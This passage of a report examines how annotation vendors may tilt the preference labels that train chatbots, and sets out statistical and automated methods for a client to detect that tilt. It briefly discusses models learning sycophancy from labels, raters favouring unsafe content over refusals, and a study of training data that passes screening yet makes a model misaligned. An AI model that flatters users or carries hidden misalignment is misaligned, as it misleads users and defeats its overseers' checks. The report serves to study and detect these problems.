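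If both the list and Anthropic's statement are accurate, a vendor shaped which sources its annotators used without telling the client. Annotators who can cite a medical journal but not a newspaper may write different answers than they otherwise would, and could come to trust some sources more than others. But there is no evidence that Surge wanted to bias the model. Banning both the New York Times, whose opinion pages lean left, and the Wall Street Journal, whose opinion pages lean right, would be an odd way to promote either side.

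Tom's Guide suspects that the real reason was copyright or licensing, though this is unconfirmed. Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data, which supports that explanation. But many of the approved sites also restrict the use of their content, and the Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar told Business Insider that they had no agreement allowing Anthropic to use it for training. Surge may have applied a copyright rule inconsistently or had another reason.

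### Surge AI's safety guidance

Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document from the same vendor that became public at about the same time. The document told annotators that most of the latest changes allowed chatbots to do more than before, and that annotators who marked an answer as unsafe although they personally thought it was fine "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it".

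That advice gives weight to annotators' own opinions only when they are more lenient than the rules seem to be. An annotator who thinks an answer is acceptable, but that the rules seem to forbid, should consider whether they have misread the rules. The published passages give no similar advice to someone who thinks an answer is dangerous but the rules seem to allow it. This would probably lead annotators to label more ambiguous items "safe". The document still limited their discretion by prohibiting all medical advice and telling them to prefer a disclaimer that sent the user to a professional.

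The guidance also told annotators to mark claims about AI taking over the world as "Unrelated to Safety". Thomas le Bonniec, a researcher on digital labour whom Inc. interviewed, saw this as evidence of a "techno-solutionist" outlook. But the rule may only reflect how the document sorted answers, which was by whether their content was dangerous. A chatbot that discusses an AI takeover doesn't help anyone cause one, and an annotator could apply the rule while being very worried about advanced AI. Still, if developers train a model on labels that treat the subject as irrelevant to safety, the model could learn to dismiss those worries, even if nobody intended it.

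Surge told Inc. that the document was several years old and "purely for our internal research", and that its examples were intentionally provocative because a model has to learn what is dangerous to be safe. Surge had last updated the document in July 2024, a year before the report. The update is consistent with the company's account, but it suggests that somebody still found the guidance useful fairly recently. If Surge used the document only for its own research, there was no outside client to mislead. Inc. describes it as guidance for annotators who train chatbots, but doesn't identify a client that had approved it or received labels based on it.

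### Disagreements and hate speech at GlobalLogic

GlobalLogic is one of several contractors that employ people to rate, rewrite and test answers from Google's AI products, including Gemini. The Nation (2025) cites an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten companies.

In September 2025, the Guardian reported that GlobalLogic raters who disagreed about an answer would meet to reach a consensus. One rater said the more domineering colleague got the other to change their rating. This fits the experiments on conformity, but forceful raters don't necessarily push the labels in one direction overall. Suppose two raters disagree on 1,000 items, one preferring the agreeable answer and the other the blunt one, and the more forceful rater always prevails. If forceful people are no more likely than others to prefer agreeable answers, each kind of answer will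 win about 500 disputes. If the more forceful rater prefers the agreeable answer in 70% of the disputes, agreeable answers will win about 700. The meetings would then shift the labels toward agreeable answers, even though no trainer has told anyone what to prefer.

The Guardian also described a vendor document that relaxed the rules on hate speech. It was no longer a safety violation for the chatbot to repeat the user's hateful language, as long as the chatbot hadn't produced it itself. Google said its policy on hate speech had not changed. In December 2024, however, it had added exceptions to its policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, including for cases where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm.

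These accounts can all be true. A user might paste in an abusive message and ask for a translation, or for help reporting it. A rater who penalised every answer that repeated a slur would make the chatbot less useful to that user. So Google could see the new instruction as a clearer application of an existing policy, while raters who had previously rejected such answers would see it as a change. The reports don't establish who wrote the instruction or whether Google approved it, so we can't treat it as evidence that GlobalLogic departed from its client's wishes.

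Google also told the Guardian that raters' scores are one of many measures it combines to judge how well its systems work, and that they don't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, a bias in the scores from GlobalLogic's raters would affect the models less than a bias in preference data used to train a reward model. It could still affect them indirectly, for example if engineers used the scores to choose between two versions of Gemini.

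Raters may have had good reasons not to dispute instructions. Goreja (2025) summarises a WIRED report that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI lost their jobs, and that many linked this to their complaints about pay, job security and conditions. The allegation concerns employment rather than labels, but raters who believe it may be less willing to challenge an instruction. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* also lists unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training among the problems facing US data workers. Both would make annotators more dependent on what a team lead tells them.

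### Older industries with the same problem

Companies that mark school exams have long had to apply short written rules consistently to thousands of answers. Todd Farley, who worked in American test scoring for about 15 years and wrote the memoir *Making the Grades* (2009), recalled a question that asked children to draw a poster showing a bicycle safety rule. A correct rule earned one point. One child drew a cyclist wearing a helmet while flying over a canal of burning oil. Some scorers thought the drawing deserved the point because of the helmet, while others thought the stunt showed that the child had missed the lesson.

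Someone has to make a ruling on that poster, and either choice is defensible. A more troubling example from Farley is a student's review of a pornographic film, which about a hundred scorers argued over. Farley thought the writing deserved the top score of six. Others wanted to give it a four because of the subject, or a zero, which is what it received. If the scoring rules were only about the quality of the writing, the scorers had added a rule about respectable subjects, apparently out of distaste rather than a plan to change the results. A memoir is one person's recollection, but this one shows how a group can add its own standard while trying to apply someone else's.

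Outsourced content moderation is even closer to annotation, because moderators at a vendor apply a technology company's rules. For *The Trauma Floor* (2019), Newton interviewed people who moderated Facebook posts for the vendor Cognizant in Phoenix. They worked from Facebook's public rules, a much longer internal document of known questions, and frequent updates. During breaking news, they also tried to agree among themselves on how to treat an image. Sometimes they agreed on the wrong answer, and managers had to explain the right one.

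A person who judged an image correctly in the morning could therefore be wrong by the afternoon without changing their mind or misreading anything. *Who Sees the Dark for AI?* (2026) describes the pressure on workers who must quickly decide whether a text is hateful or merely offensive, or whether a model's refusal is too broad, while their employers often measure speed and agreement.

When a moderator wrongly removes a post, its author will often notice and can appeal. Nobody is notified when an annotator prefers the wrong answer, so a mistaken ruling on preference data is less likely to draw an outside complaint.

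### Why someone has to interpret the rules

A client can't solve the problem by forbidding interpretation. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, compare annotators with judges, who must apply general laws to cases that lawmakers didn't foresee. They use "discretion" for the room that annotators have to decide which answer is better, and divide pairs of answers into three groups:

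- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

In the food truck case, "respect the user's choices" might conflict with "avoid harm", since the first would favour the plain resignation letter and the second the one with warnings. If the guidelines contained only "don't help with crime", they would not favour either letter. An annotator has to use discretion in both situations.

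Adding a principle may settle pairs where the existing principles favor neither response, but it may also conflict with those principles on other pairs. A client can reduce conflicts by deleting or narrowing contested principles, but then more pairs will have no principle that applies.

Buyl and colleagues estimated how often these situations arise in two public datasets on safety, one from Anthropic and one called PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier project that asked the public how AI should behave, and had GPT-4o judge which answer in each pair each principle favoured. The principles conflicted on about 15% to 20% of pairs, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference.

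They also measured how annotators resolved conflicts between any two principles:

priority of X over Y = conflicts in which the annotator sided with X / all conflicts between X and Y in which the annotator chose an answer

Suppose annotators face 100 conflicts between respecting a user's choices and avoiding harm, and side with the user's choices in 50, a priority of 0.5. If a lead's ruling raises the count to 90, the priority rises to 0.9. The increase shows that annotators are weighing the principles differently, but the client still has to find out who introduced the change and decide whether it would have approved.

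In Anthropic's data, annotators tended to give high priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. They tended to give low priority to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle took priority in every case. The low priority of helpfulness is unsurprising because this part of the data was about avoiding harm, and it isn't evidence that anyone had steered the annotators.

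Even when the principles favoured the same answer, annotators chose the other one in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% for the general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary and warn that annotators have excessive and largely unexamined power. The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because the researchers chose the principles themselves, and an annotator could go against the consensus while following the project's actual instructions. The consensus also depended on how GPT-4o interpreted vague principles such as "reject cruelty". When the researchers tested GPT-4o as an annotator, it went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, largely because it was agreeing with its own earlier judgements.

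The comparison with judges is more persuasive. Judges normally give reasons, other courts can correct them, and precedents develop slowly. An annotation project can adopt a precedent in an afternoon, and a model may then repeat it in millions of conversations. Buyl and colleagues also draw on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that similar cases should be treated alike. If a vendor's ruling is fair, the vendor should be able to explain why the ruling treats two similar answers differently.

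### Four questions that separate a ruling from steering

Because every vendor has to interpret guidelines, a client needs to know when an interpretation becomes steering. It can ask four questions about a ruling:

1. Who had the authority to make it?
2. Did the client know about it?
3. Does it follow from the written guidelines?
4. Would the vendor apply it in the same way if the politics were reversed?

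A vendor's authority to interpret guidelines depends on the contract and normal practice. A client may let the vendor's leads answer routine questions so that it isn't asked about every unclear pair. But permission to explain "fair on contested topics" doesn't let them decide that only one party's claims need a counterargument.

A client knows about a ruling only if it understands what the ruling does, and one line in a tracker with thousands of entries may not be enough for that. A client that read "respect the user's perspective" could reasonably think the ruling concerned tone, while annotators had learned to choose answers that agreed with users' mistakes. If a vendor described a ruling one way to annotators and another way to the client, that would be strong evidence of concealment.

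The written guidelines give a clear answer to the third question only when a ruling contradicts them. A vendor steering labels carefully would keep to ambiguous items and make rulings that fit the guidelines, so careless steering is easier to detect with this question than skilful steering.

The client applies the reversal question by changing the political side and keeping everything else the same. If annotators must add criticism of the government to an answer about a Democratic president's border policy, they should do the same for a Republican president's. Surge's guidance required annotators to refuse to write an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda, so they should also refuse to write one making the same claim about all evangelical Christians.

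The method works for other values too. In the food truck case, the lead told annotators to prefer the answer that respected the user's decision. The client could reverse the case so the user wants to turn down the food truck and keep a dull job, and one answer adds two unrequested sentences about the rewards of taking risks. If annotators prefer that answer, they aren't really following a rule about respecting users' decisions.

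A fair rule can still produce different answers for different sides. Evidence may strongly support one political claim and contradict another, and a rule that demanded equal praise for both would make the chatbot less accurate. But the vendor should be able to justify the difference with a reason that doesn't mention a side, such as the strength of the evidence, and apply that reason in every case. In the invented example, the lead who ruled on rent control and immigration would have to explain why only rent control counted as a question of values.

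The table applies the four questions to the main cases.

| Case | Who made the rule? | Did the client know? | Does it follow from the written rules? | Would it survive a reversal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's worked examples | The client | Yes | Only partly, since "be unbiased" names no side | Doubtful, judging by the published examples |
| Surge's website list | Apparently the vendor | No, according to Anthropic | Unknown | No political pattern is obvious |
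| Surge's safety guidance | Surge, for its own research by its account | Possibly no outside client | These were the written rules | Unknown |
| GlobalLogic's hate speech rule | Unclear | Unclear | Plausibly, given Google's exceptions | No reported difference between targets |
| GlobalLogic's consensus meetings | The more forceful rater, by one account | Unknown | Varies by item | Depends on who prevails |
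| Farley's film review | The scorers or their supervisors | Unknown | Doubtful, if the rules concerned only writing | An equally good review of another film might have scored higher |
| Facebook moderation in Phoenix | Mainly the client, through the vendor | Largely | Partly, through frequent updates | Unknown |

None of these cases combines a clear lean with a client that didn't know about it. The website list comes closest on secrecy, but it has no obvious political lean. xAI's examples do have one, but the client chose it. To show that a vendor had steered the labels, someone would need evidence of a lean, of the client's ignorance of it, and of intent.

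A failed reversal can't prove intent, because a lead can make a biased ruling in good faith. Messages about the desired result would be better evidence, and so would a lead's decision to keep the ruling after someone pointed out the double standard. The client would want to correct the labels either way, but it would have a much stronger complaint against a vendor that acted deliberately.

### Is a client's tilt any better?

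The definition of steering is meant to protect the client's right to decide, not the people who use the chatbot. Snoswell argues that every major AI system reflects its creator's worldview, and that companies differ mainly in how open they are about it. In this view, Microsoft Copilot has a risk-averse corporate outlook and Claude emphasizes safety, just as Grok reflects Musk's opinions. Jeremy Blackburn, a computing professor whom Czopek interviewed, similarly said that all models are aligned to some set of ideals.

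A client's approval doesn't make a rule good. In 2025, Global News carried a Reuters investigation of Meta's chatbot standards, which the company's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved. The standards allowed chatbots to generate false medical information and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. They also allowed romantic roleplay with children until Meta removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. A vendor that quietly taught annotators to reject such answers would still have been steering the labels away from what the client wanted.

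That example suggests that steering doesn't always produce a worse model, but it doesn't justify vendors secretly correcting their clients. Reuters could ask Meta about its rules because Meta had written them down and was responsible for them. If a vendor secretly changed the labels, neither the client nor the public could judge whether the change was an improvement, and the next vendor to do so might have worse aims. A vendor that disagrees with a client's rules could instead refuse the work, object in writing or take its concerns to a regulator.

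Client openness is also limited in practice. Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford data ethicist, told Business Insider that little is known about how companies such as OpenAI and Meta train their chatbots on polarising issues. Users may therefore know no more about a client's chosen tilt than about a vendor's. But a client can disclose its own choices if it wants to, or if a law requires it. If a vendor has steered the labels, the client may publish its guidelines in good faith and still mislead users about what the model learned.

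## How can a client detect a tilt that all annotators share?

Since agreement between annotators can't reveal a shared tilt, a client has to compare its labels with something the vendor's training hasn't influenced. The comparison labels can come from people who never had the training, the same annotators before they had it, annotators who had different training, or a second version of the same item with the sides reversed.

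A client may suspect that its vendor's annotators favour answers that agree with the user. To test this, it can ask someone who hasn't seen the labels to mark the more agreeable answer in each test pair, then compare how often different groups choose that answer.

### People who have read only the guidelines

The client can give the same pairs to new readers who have only the written guidelines. If the vendor's annotators choose the agreeable answer 70% of the time and the new readers choose it 50%, and chance can't explain the difference, something besides the written guidelines is influencing the annotators. It may be a ruling, but there are innocent explanations too.

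Annotators may have learned to notice mistakes that newcomers miss. If the blunt answers contain more errors, better fact-checking would lead annotators to choose more of the agreeable ones. The client can check this by adding clear items whose answers it has verified. Annotators who do better than newcomers on those items have learned something useful, but that wouldn't explain a preference for agreeable answers in ambiguous pairs where neither answer contains an error.

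The client may also have approved clarifications that were never added to the guidelines, so the new readers need those too. Or the vendor may have hired people who already had the tilt. To separate the effects of hiring and training, the client can randomly assign applicants from one group to either go through onboarding or only read the guidelines.

The test should use ambiguous pairs, because a ruling changes few labels on clear ones. The client can find ambiguous pairs by choosing those on which one group of readers splits, but a different group should provide the comparison with the annotators. If the same group did both, the client would choose some pairs on which its readers had split by chance. The group would then look more evenly divided than it really is, which could exaggerate its difference from the annotators.

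### How many labels a test needs

A common standard is a 5% test with 80% power. If there is no real difference between two groups, the test wrongly reports one 5% of the time. If there is a difference of the size the client is looking for, the test finds it 80% of the time. The number of independent labels needed from each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

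Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of agreeable choices in the two groups. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The table assumes that the new readers split evenly on ambiguous pairs.

| Annotators' share of agreeable choices on ambiguous pairs | Labels per group, ambiguous pairs only | Labels per group, all pairs (30% ambiguous) |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,560 | 17,400 |
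| 60% | 385 | 4,350 |
| 70% | 90 | 1,080 |
| 90% | 17 | 265 |

The last column also assumes that both groups choose the agreeable answer half the time on clear pairs. A shift from 50% to 60% on the ambiguous pairs then raises the overall rate from 50% to only 53%, and the client needs about eleven times as many labels to detect it. If only 6% of pairs were ambiguous, as in the earlier batch of 10,000, the client would need about 109,000 labels per group.

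These figures are minimums, because labels from one cohort (a group of annotators trained together) aren't independent. An annotator who dislikes lectures brings that dislike to every pair. If each person labels 20 pairs and any two labels from the same person have a correlation of 0.05, the client needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many labels, so 385 becomes about 750. The 0.05 is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a given number of labels is more useful when spread across more annotators.

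The client must also decide whether to collect more pairs or more labels per pair. When Korn and Welty simulated this choice for AI benchmarks, adding items helped more than adding raters if the aim was to match a majority vote. Testing for an average lean is a fairly similar aim, so the client should probably spread its labels over many pairs.

Testing for several leans at once also raises the risk of false alarms. A client that runs 20 separate tests at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average, even if nothing is wrong. It can lower the threshold for each test to 0.25% (5% divided by 20), but detecting a shift from 50% to 60% then takes about 730 independent labels per group instead of 385.

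### The same annotators before and after a calibration session

Annotators can label a set of pairs before a calibration session and again afterwards. Because the people are the same, differences in hiring can't explain a change. The client should count how many labels change in each direction. For example, 60 labels might change on ambiguous pairs, 45 towards the agreeable answer and 15 towards the blunt one. If the changes were independent and equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would happen less than one time in a thousand.

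Such a result suggests that something moved the labels in one direction, but the session may have corrected a real mistake, such as a habit of penalising any answer that began with a compliment. The client can ask why a sample of the labels changed and check whether the guidelines support the reasons given.

Some labels would have changed even without a session. People are inconsistent, get tired and remember their earlier choices. The client can have a second group label the same pairs twice with no session in between, then subtract that group's change from the first group's.

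Asking annotators what changed is less reliable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) compared the reasons people gave for their choices with the features that best predicted those choices. The participants with the most stable responses used very few features but named relatively more as relevant.

A client that didn't plan a test in advance can look for sudden changes in its existing labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to check whether label distributions shift around events such as a rubric update or a change in vendor policy. The client has to allow for changes in the mix of prompts and in the model that wrote the answers, since either could cause the same shift. This method would also miss a tilt that annotators learned during onboarding, before they produced any labels.

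### Cohorts with different trainers or examples

Random assignment gives better evidence of what caused a difference. The client can have the vendor randomly assign new recruits to different trainers or sets of worked examples, then give everyone the same ambiguous pairs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this design on a small scale, teaching people different rules for judging a delivery game. If recruits who studied one set of examples choose the agreeable answer much more often, the training probably caused the difference, because the groups should have been similar beforehand.

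The cohorts have to stay similar. If recruits who fail the qualification test leave before labelling the test pairs, the remaining groups may differ because each answer key removed different people. The client should have all recruits label the test pairs before anyone is dismissed. It should also keep the cohorts in separate chat channels, because a ruling given to one may otherwise reach the other.

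With only one cohort per set of examples, the client can't tell whether the cohorts' labels differ because of the examples or because of something else, such as one group having a more persuasive trainer or an outspoken member. Collecting more labels from the same two cohorts won't separate these explanations.

If the client counts each cohort as one observation, three cohorts per set still aren't enough to meet the 5% standard. There are 20 ways to divide six cohorts into two groups of three. Even if all three cohorts with one set leaned further than all three with the other, chance alone would produce that result in 2 of the 20 divisions, or 10%. With four cohorts per set, the probability falls to 2 in 70, or about 3%, which meets the standard.

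A difference between cohorts doesn't show which one is right, since one trainer may have corrected more mistakes. Verified clear items help here too. Agreement between cohorts is also inconclusive if every trainer learned the same slanted reading from the same lead, so at least some cohorts need a trainer or a set of examples from the client.

### Mirrored items

A client can use mirrored items to test the earlier reversal question experimentally. The client writes two versions of an item, with the politics or the user's opinion reversed, and randomly assigns each annotator one version. Because no annotator sees both, annotators can't deliberately make their answers consistent.

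To test for sycophancy, the client keeps the two answers the same and changes the user's opinion. One answer might argue that a rent freeze would help tenants, and the other that it would reduce the supply of housing. The user supports a freeze in one version and opposes it in the other.

Suppose annotators choose the answer in favour of a rent freeze 80% of the time when the user supports one and 30% when the user opposes one. The 50-point gap measures how much the user's opinion influenced their choice. The average of the two figures, 55%, indicates how much annotators liked that answer regardless of the user's opinion. The client can therefore separate a preference for agreeing with the user from a preference for rent freezes.

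The gap alone doesn't prove that training caused it, because people tend to prefer agreement even without training. If people who have read only the guidelines show a gap of 20 points on the same items, the other 30 points come from the annotators' training, hiring or experience. Comparing two gaps takes more data than comparing two shares. Detecting a 10-point difference between the gaps takes about 780 independent labels for each version from each group, or over 3,100 in total.

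A client can test for political tilt with items about two invented senators who belong to different parties but have identical records. Real politicians are less suitable because their records differ. Annotators may recognise the invented items as tests unless the client mixes them with ordinary work.

Mirroring can't detect a lean that applies equally to both sides. If a ruling tells annotators to prefer cautious answers for everyone, swapping the party or the user's opinion won't reveal the lean. The client would need new readers or differently trained cohorts to find it.

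### Describing what a dataset rewards

In all of these tests, the client has to decide which tilt to look for. Several newer methods search a preference dataset for patterns and describe them in words, which can suggest tilts to test for.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to compress a dataset into a short list of principles from which a language model can reproduce the labels. Their method has five steps:

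1. A language model sees individual pairs and the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that could explain it, such as "select the more polite output".
2. Software groups similar principles.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs, and the software counts how often the result matches the annotator's choice.
5. The software keeps the principles that help most.

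On invented data with known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, the method often recovered principles close to those rules. A second test used AlpacaEval, a dataset of human judgements, with its labels reversed. An AI judge matched 27% of the reversed labels without a list of principles, and 66% with principles learned from other reversed pairs. The method can therefore find preferences that differ from the language model's own, at least when they affect the whole dataset.

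A tilt that affects only a rare kind of item is harder to find. By default, the method discards any principle that applies to fewer than 10% of pairs. Only 6% of the earlier batch of 10,000 comparisons involved agreement with the user, so the method would discard a principle about agreement even if it explained those labels perfectly. The client can lower the threshold or analyse one kind of request at a time.

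Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start with a list of 40 traits, including "agrees more with the user" and "agrees with user even if factually incorrect". For each trait, an AI judge picks the answer that shows more of it, or says that the trait doesn't distinguish them. The software then calculates:

strength = kappa × share of pairs on which the answers differ in the trait

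Kappa compares the AI judge's picks with the annotators' choices. In a sample from Chatbot Arena, structured formatting had a strength of 0.17, greater length 0.16 and factual correctness 0.11. A strong preference gets a low score if it affects only a small share of pairs. For example, the four invented rulings raised the share of agreeable choices to 77%, but only on 6% of the pairs, so the strength across all pairs is only about 0.03. On the affected pairs alone, it would be about 0.53.

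The toolkit can also compare groups of annotators. In MultiPref, experts and non-experts rewarded similar traits, but non-experts favoured longer answers more (0.37, against 0.30 to 0.32 for experts). When the researchers split each group's labels into two sets, the strengths differed by no more than 0.02 between the two sets, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap between experts and non-experts on length. A client could compare trained annotators with new readers in the same way.

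Two of the researchers checked the AI judge against their own labels for ten traits on 101 pairs of answers. When a trait applied, the judge used in the main experiments matched their labels 88% of the time on average, but only 64% for factual correctness. None of the ten traits concerned agreeing with the user. The preset list has no political traits, although users can add their own traits or have the software propose some.

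*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes a method that finds how paired answers differ before using the labels. The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one embedding in each pair from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks data into a few recurring parts, then finds 32 typical differences, about four of which apply to a given pair. A language model describes each difference in words, and a second model checks the description on other pairs. Finally, a regression uses the labels to estimate how each difference affects an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

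Using the method, the researchers found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning in Chatbot Arena by 31 percentage points, and that users often chose unsafe content instead. They reversed the 1,000 labels most strongly affected and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no loss of overall performance. So a client that finds a tilt can also use the method to locate the labels that need correcting.

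A client could also easily mistake a pattern in the labels for political bias. In the Community Alignment dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. But 75% of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, and the examples suggested that these answers lost simply because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked.

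In tests by Movva and colleagues, the method's features predicted annotators' choices with a score of 0.67, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A full reward model scored 0.77. At least one active feature matched the annotator's written explanation 60% of the time, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features. Three outside researchers found 41 of 47 features helpful. In the team's comparison with an older method, 43 of the new method's 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

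One weakness of the method for detecting sycophancy is that it analyses answers without the prompt, while whether an answer agrees with the user depends on what the user said. Including the prompt barely improved predictions on average, perhaps because answers often reveal the question. It helped somewhat more on Anthropic's data.

The same regression can test whether two groups reward a feature differently. Movva and colleagues used it to compare annotators by country, age and politics, adding a separate effect for each group:

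P(A beats B) = σ(α + (β + δ_group) × feature + γ × difference in length)

The function σ converts the total into a probability, and δ is how far a group departs from the general preference β. A client could group the labels by cohort instead of country, or by whether they were made before or after the session. It could then search all the features for a change without guessing which one the training affected.

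### Newer methods and their limits

A list of principles may not reveal a ruling that changed which principle wins when two conflict. For example, "respect the user's wishes" and "correct mistakes" could both appear on the list before and after a ruling that reversed their priority. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that such lists don't specify these priorities. They applied the same lists in two ways, by giving the whole list to an AI judge and by counting how many principles favoured each answer. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs, or 78% after the researchers refined the principles.

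Clifford and colleagues also found that different procedures can produce quite different lists of principles that reproduce the labels equally well. Even with refined principles, AI judges matched only about 66% of the original choices. A client should therefore treat a principle on such a list as a hypothesis about why annotators chose as they did, and test it.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes software that infers a person's preferences from their choices, states them in plain language and asks the person to confirm or edit them. In experiments on moral dilemmas and films, with about 450 people each, these edits could improve predictions of later choices. An annotator could similarly object that a stated preference was a trainer's rule they had been following. But the method's named dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between chatbot answers,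 compared with roughly 14% to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines, so it would leave most differences between answers unnamed.

Two other methods look for misleading shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026) searched a benchmark of human preferences and found several known biases without specifying them in advance. In the mathematics section, for example, a teacherly opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. *RewardExplainer* (2026) examines a trained reward model instead of the labels, and filters its proposed explanations with counterfactual tests. Using 50 pairs of answers, it identified six suspected shortcuts in one reward model, including a preference for polished or prestigious language.

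The RewardExplainer researchers then rewrote losing answers to add a suspect trait without changing their substance. Training on these pairs reduced the bias more than training on the same amount of ordinary preference data. A client that suspects its annotators favor flattery could test this with similar rewrites, by adding a compliment to one of two equally good answers and measuring how often annotators choose it.

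### Where detection fails

No group of readers is neutral. If the client's new readers like warm answers, annotators who have correctly learned to prefer more reserved ones will look biased towards bluntness. Using readers from several backgrounds would show how widely honest interpretations vary, but the client still has to decide which interpretation it wants.

A mismatch between the stated criteria and the labels doesn't prove steering either, because a client could find one in data from a vendor that had taught no slanted ruling. In Chen, Zheng and Zhu's *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 1,396 people said how much seven qualities of an answer mattered to them and then rated 29,347 answers. Length, formatting and refusal language, which the survey hadn't asked about, were linked to the ratings at least as strongly as the researchers' measures of the seven qualities.

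A tilt can also concern a subject that nobody thought to test. Mirrored items about immigration won't reveal a lean on nuclear power, and a general description of the dataset may not show it if the subject is rare. Test pairs about nuclear power won't reveal the lean either if both answers in every pair are equally favourable to nuclear power, because annotators then have no chance to show a preference.

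Movva and colleagues show how much the differences between answers depend on the way developers generate them. Two projects gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. One collected answers from 21 models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage. The other asked a single model for answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content. The first set would be less useful for finding a lean on a particular issue. A client can check how the answers differ before paying for any labels.

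A careful reviewer who checks labels one at a time can still miss a tilt, because each choice may be defensible on its own. Similarly, *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

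## Which working practices limit a vendor's influence over the labels?

A client can run a project so that the vendor has fewer chances to decide what the guidelines mean. The evidence for doing this is mostly indirect. Some practices come from vendors' own advice. Experiments on groups and worked examples suggest that others should help, but they don't show how much any practice would reduce the vendor's influence on the labels in a real project.

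### A log of rulings that the client approves

Mercor recommends a clarification tracker in which the vendor's and client's leads answer annotators' questions together. To limit the vendor's discretion, the client should also require that someone on its own staff approve each answer before it takes effect, and that reviewers cite the relevant tracker entry when they return a label on an ambiguous item. Without that citation, reviewers can keep teaching annotators an interpretation that was never recorded in the tracker.

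Each entry should record the original pair, the ruling, the reason for it, who proposed it, who objected and which kind of answer it favours. In the earlier example, a lead made four rulings that each looked fair but all favoured agreeable answers. A column marked "agreeable" or "blunt" would make that pattern easy to see. Someone outside the vendor should fill in the column, because leads may not notice their own bias.

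If the client records which ruling applied to each item, as Mercor advises for versions of the instructions, it can undo a bad ruling by relabeling only the items that ruling affected. In the batch of 10,000 comparisons, the four rulings covered 400, so undoing all four would require relabeling only 4% of the batch.

The main drawback of having the client approve rulings is the time it takes. Approving 40 rulings a week at five minutes each would take more than three hours. A client with less time could approve only rulings that affect many items or concern politics, safety or the user's opinions, and check a random sample of the rest. But the client has to sort the rulings itself, because otherwise the vendor will decide which ones the client sees.

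### Attending or recording sessions

Client staff can check a trainer's emphasis and choice of cases, which a log doesn't capture, by attending onboarding and calibration sessions or reviewing the vendor's recordings of them.

Trainers may behave differently when the client is in the room, so it helps if the vendor records every session and the client chooses afterwards which ones to review. If slanted advice comes up in 10 of 40 sessions, a client that reviews four at random has a 70% chance of picking at least one of them, but the chance falls to 10% if the advice comes up in only one session. The reviewer also has to recognise the advice as slanted.

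Recording may discourage annotators from admitting confusion or arguing with a lead, which would make the sessions less useful. The client can reduce this problem by agreeing not to use recordings to assess individual annotators. The client also needs to see practice items and reviewers' comments, because these can teach a standard about as well as a meeting can.

### Labels from before a discussion

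Before a calibration session, each annotator can label the items alone, and the project can store those labels separately from the final ones. The session leader can still change annotators' minds, but the client will have a record of their original labels, which is more reliable than asking them later what they thought.

Annotators who label alone first may also be slightly harder to influence. This seemed to be true of Sherif's participants, although even pairs whose members had started alone largely converged.

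This practice takes little more than a few minutes of labelling and an extra column of data. It also lets the client decide later which labels to use. The client might train on the final labels where the discussion corrected a factual mistake, and keep the annotators' original split where it only settled a matter of taste.

Labels from before a calibration session already contain any tilt that annotators learned in onboarding. Recruits should therefore label some ambiguous items before training starts, so that the client can later run the statistical tests for a shared tilt.

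### Examples and answer keys from the client

The client can supply the worked examples itself so that the vendor doesn't choose what annotators notice. It can draw pairs of answers at random from the real data, decide which answer in each pair is better, and check whether one kind is preferred too often. Variety probably matters more than the number of examples, since workers on the datasets Parmar and colleagues studied copied patterns even when they had many examples.

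Equal numbers aren't always appropriate, since the evidence may strongly favour one side. It is better to show a contested case twice, with the sides reversed, and give the same reason for both verdicts. Annotators who see the food truck case next to the one about keeping a dull job can learn that the rule concerns unrequested advice rather than approval of risky plans.

The client can score only the clear items on the qualification test and record answers to the ambiguous ones without counting them. The careful candidate who failed the hypothetical 50-item test would then pass with a perfect score. However, a test with fewer scored items measures ability less precisely.

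Writing examples takes time from people who know what the client wants, and annotators may still interpret the guidelines differently from the client. OpenAI's researchers gave Scale examples in 2019 and still often disagreed with its annotators.

### Changing session leaders

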